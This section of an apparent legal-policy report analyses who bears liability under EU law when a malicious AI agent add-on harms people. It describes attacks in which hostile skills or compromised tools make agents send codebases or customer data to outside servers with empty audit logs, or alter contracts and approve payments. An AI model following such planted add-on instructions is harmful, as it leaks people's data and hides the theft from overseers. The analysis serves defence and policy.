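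## Who is answerable when an add-on causes harm

Removing a hostile add-on stops further damage, but somebody may still have to compensate the people it harmed. Five parties could share the blame: the add-on's author, the marketplace that listed it, the client's vendor, the model's developer and the organisation that deployed the agent. One company can fill two of these roles, as Anthropic does as the vendor of Claude Code and the developer of Claude. In the EU, who has to pay depends on the kind of harm, whether the author was acting commercially, and sometimes whether the add-on counts as software.

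### What each party controls and can know

| Party | What it controls | What it can know | What it accepts or disclaims in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Instructions, scripts and later versions | What the add-on is for, but not what data the agent can reach | Often supplies the add-on "as is", under an open source licence |
| Marketplace | Listing, ranking and removal, but not copies already installed | The files it has scanned, but often not who wrote them | Scan results apply only to the version it scanned |
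| Client vendor | Permissions, updates and default settings | How the client handles add-ons | Anthropic does not audit the connectors it lists; OpenAI tells companies to do their own security reviews |
| Model developer | Training against hostile text | Results of its own tests | Publishes attack success rates, which are not a guarantee |
| Deploying organisation | The data and credentials the agent gets | Its own data and tasks | Makes promises to customers in contracts and privacy notices |

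The MIT licence, an open source licence from the 1980s, provides software "as is" and rules out claims against the author for damages.

Add-on authors can't predict how much harm a mistake will do. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code. Marketplaces often can't tell honest authors from criminals. By one count, ClawHavoc included 1,184 skills, all published by twelve accounts that had looked no different from those of ordinary newcomers. OpenAI reviewed the original ChatGPT plugins before publication, but the major skill marketplaces require no security review.

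Client vendors have more control over installed add-ons, but their advice leaves much of the responsibility with users. Li and colleagues quote Anthropic's recommendation to "only install Skills from trusted sources". This is hard to follow when the marketplace's operators don't know who the source is.

### A skill that leaks customer data

In February 2026, the security company Mitiga published a skill presented as a testing tool on skills.sh to show how a leak could happen. According to Li and colleagues, the skill sent a developer's entire codebase to an outside server after four user interactions, and the audit log stayed empty.

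Suppose an employee at a French online shop installs a similar skill to sort complaints. The skill sorts them well but also sends customers' names, addresses and order histories to its author.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding, makes the shop responsible for protecting this data because the shop decides why and how to use it. The shop must report the breach to its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the shop must also tell the affected customers, who would be hard to identify from an empty log.

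Customers can claim compensation from the shop, including for distress. The shop avoids paying only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. That would be hard to prove if the shop had let an unreviewed skill read the whole customer database.

A client vendor or model developer that processes the data on the shop's behalf has its own duty to keep it secure. But if the employee used a personal account, the shop may lack the contract the GDPR requires for this processing. The skill's author is answerable for taking the data, if anyone can find them. A marketplace that only supplied the skill's files never handled the customers' data, so the GDPR gives customers little basis for a claim against it.

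Under contract law, too, customers would claim against the shop, since they made no agreement with the author or the marketplace. The shop can then try to recover its costs. Its claim against the client vendor depends on their agreement, and the vendor may reply that it told its own customers to review add-ons themselves. The author's licence probably rules out claims for an honest mistake. Many legal systems don't let people disclaim liability for deliberate harm, but that rule is little help if the thief is anonymous. The shop would probably bear most of the cost.

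### When product liability applies

EU product liability law lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) contains the new rules, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). They apply to products that reach the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

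The new directive would do little for the shop's customers, because it covers only certain kinds of harm. The table assumes that the add-on or client was defective and that somebody is liable for it.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Customers' addresses leak | Not by itself, because it excludes data leaks and privacy infringements |
| The leak causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Possibly |
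| The shop loses its sales records | No, because only people can claim, and only for data they don't use professionally |
| A home user loses family photos | Yes, unless they can recover them at no cost |
| A hidden change to a machine's software injures someone | Yes |

A client is software, so its vendor counts as a manufacturer. The vendor can also be liable for a defective component if it supplied the component or agreed to its integration. Making an add-on technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting others is not enough. A vendor would therefore probably not be liable for a skill copied from an unknown website, but it might be for a plugin it presents as part of its product. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a television advertised with a video app that the buyer has to download from another company, where the manufacturers of the television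 and the app are both liable for defects in the app. A client vendor's plugin directory falls somewhere between the copied skill and the television app, and courts will have to decide how much approval a listing implies.

The client may also be defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Under the directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. That weakens the argument that a user who clicked "trust" accepted the risk, although a court can reduce compensation if the user's fault contributed to the damage. The vendor cannot exclude this liability in its terms or reduce it on the grounds that a criminal exploited the flaw. If the model was the defective component, its developer can also be liable.

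Marketplaces have more limited liability. A marketplace that distributes its own copies of add-ons might count as a distributor, and similar rules apply to a consumer platform that appears to be the seller. Either is liable only if no responsible business in the EU can be found and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. A marketplace that doesn't know who its publishers are could easily fail to name either.

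The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is difficult when logs can't show which text led an agent to act. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or link that the injured person has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can still try to rebut this presumption.

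### Plain-language instructions and open source

The directive treats software as a product, but not information. The directive's explanatory text excludes the content of e-books and media files, and even "the mere source code of software". A skill without scripts is hard to classify under this distinction, because a person can read it like a manual but its author wrote it to direct a machine.

The directive does treat one kind of machine-controlling file as a product, namely the digital designs that tools such as 3D printers use to make physical objects. An injured person could argue by analogy that a skill is a product too. The skill's author could reply that lawmakers chose to include these design files and not others. The author's reading seems closer to the wording, but courts have yet to settle the question.

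The definition of a component is wider and covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible". A client vendor that builds a faulty instruction file into its product could therefore be liable even if the file's author is not.

The same problem arises in the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a binding EU regulation on the security of digital products. Its definition of software, as reproduced on the unofficial site cyberresilienceact.eu, refers to "computer code". Read literally, the definition covers a script that deletes old files but not an English sentence telling an agent to delete them, even though an add-on's author could use either to cause the same damage.

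Both laws also exempt open source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Posting a free skill on GitHub does not normally make its author liable. Charging for it counts as commercial activity, and so does requiring users' personal data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that donations don't count unless users effectively have to donate to get the software. If a company builds somebody's free skill into a commercial product, the company can be liable for the skill's defects, but the original author is not.

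The Cyber Resilience Act has lighter rules for what it calls open-source software stewards. The law firm DLA Piper describes these as organisations, other than manufacturers, that systematically support open-source products intended for commercial use. The Agentic AI Foundation might count as a steward for some of the software it hosts. According to Linklaters, another law firm, the Commission's draft guidance assigned responsibility to whoever publishes and effectively controls a project. A volunteer does not become responsible just by having permission to change the project's code.

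### Who has to report an attack

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, along with severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem.

2. It sends a full notification within 72 hours.

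3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that "all entities" must report, which is too broad. The online shop is not a manufacturer, so it reports the leak under the GDPR instead. TechTarget, a technology news site, says that open-source stewards also have reporting duties, and that severe incidents include malicious code being introduced or run in a product.

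The client vendor's duty is less clear. If the skill exploited a bug in the client, the vendor would have to report it. If the client was working as designed when it followed the skill, the vendor could argue that there was no vulnerability, as vendors already do when users have accepted a trust prompt. The theft might still count as a severe incident, but only if it affected the security of the client and not just the shop's data.

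Vendors must also report exploited flaws in third-party components when attackers can use them against the vendors' own products. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this duty continues after a vendor stops supporting a product. Google would therefore have to report an actively exploited flaw in Gemini CLI even after retiring the tool.

Remote MCP servers are another difficult case. Lewis Silkin quotes the Commission's guidance that software that runs only remotely is not covered for that reason alone. A client vendor's own server can fall under the act if the client needs it to work, but a third party's server usually would not. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes this guidance, published on 27 July 2026, as non-binding, but the firm expects authorities to rely on it. Most of the act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

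### Duties under the AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. Its main duties apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and a 2026 amendment postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. Providers will have to manage risks and protect the system against attacks. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep logs.

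Sorting complaints would not normally be high-risk. But if the shop installed a skill that made a general-purpose agent rank job applicants, the shop could take on the provider's duties by changing the system's intended purpose. The legal consequences for the company that installs a skill could therefore be large, even if the skill is only a page of plain text and its author faces none.

### What security agencies advise

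On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guidance applies more directly to add-ons, but it is not binding.

The agencies recommend a registry of trusted third-party components and a regularly checked allowlist of tools and versions. They also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. They refer to the zero-trust guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for broader security design. Zero trust means checking each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

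In one scenario from the guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out every action. The agencies tell organisations to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies, but don't say how to divide liability between a company and its suppliers.

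They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Following this advice would have protected the shop's customers, but it would also rule out much of what companies buy agents to do. The Australian Signals Directorate has since repeated parts of their advice. In July it told organisations to validate third-party tools (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), and in August it recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

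### Where the duties should fall

The best argument for putting more duties on marketplaces and client vendors is that they can fix a problem once for everyone. AIR, cited by Li and colleagues, found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills relied on at least one outside source of instructions that could change later. Together, these skills had 6.7 million installations. AIR's figures need independent confirmation here too, but searching for such links would clearly take less work for a marketplace than for thousands of small companies.

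Customers also cannot add some protections themselves. Plugin4Shell arose from a missing commit check that only the vendor of a closed client could add, and vendors responded differently. Li and colleagues propose that clients tie a user's approval to the exact contents of a skill and ask again after significant changes. Pplware's *Um padrão para todos os agentes de IA* reports that engineers worry one compromised plugin in the shared Agent Plugins format could now spread through several clients.

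One argument for holding the installer responsible instead is that only it knows what its agent needs to do and what data it holds. A marketplace can't tell whether a complaint-sorting skill will run on invented examples or on a database of real customers. Strict duties on suppliers could also drive away volunteers and favour large companies that can afford lawyers. EU lawmakers exempted non-commercial open source to avoid hampering innovation and research. BDO's *Cyber risks of AI supply chains* says that under Australian government policy, agencies retain responsibility for risks from third parties.

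The shop should be responsible for giving the agent its entire customer database, since nobody else could have prevented that. But it can't verify every publisher or repair a closed client, and most small companies can't review every skill. If lawmakers add duties, they would probably do more good by placing them on client vendors than on marketplaces, because an employee can bypass a marketplace by copying a skill from a website, but an agent still needs a client to act on it. Lawmakers could reasonably require vendors to block known malicious versions, ask for approval again when an add-on changes and keep records of what it did. These duties would not make vendors responsible for everything third parties write, and they would give the shop better evidence when its customers ask what happened.
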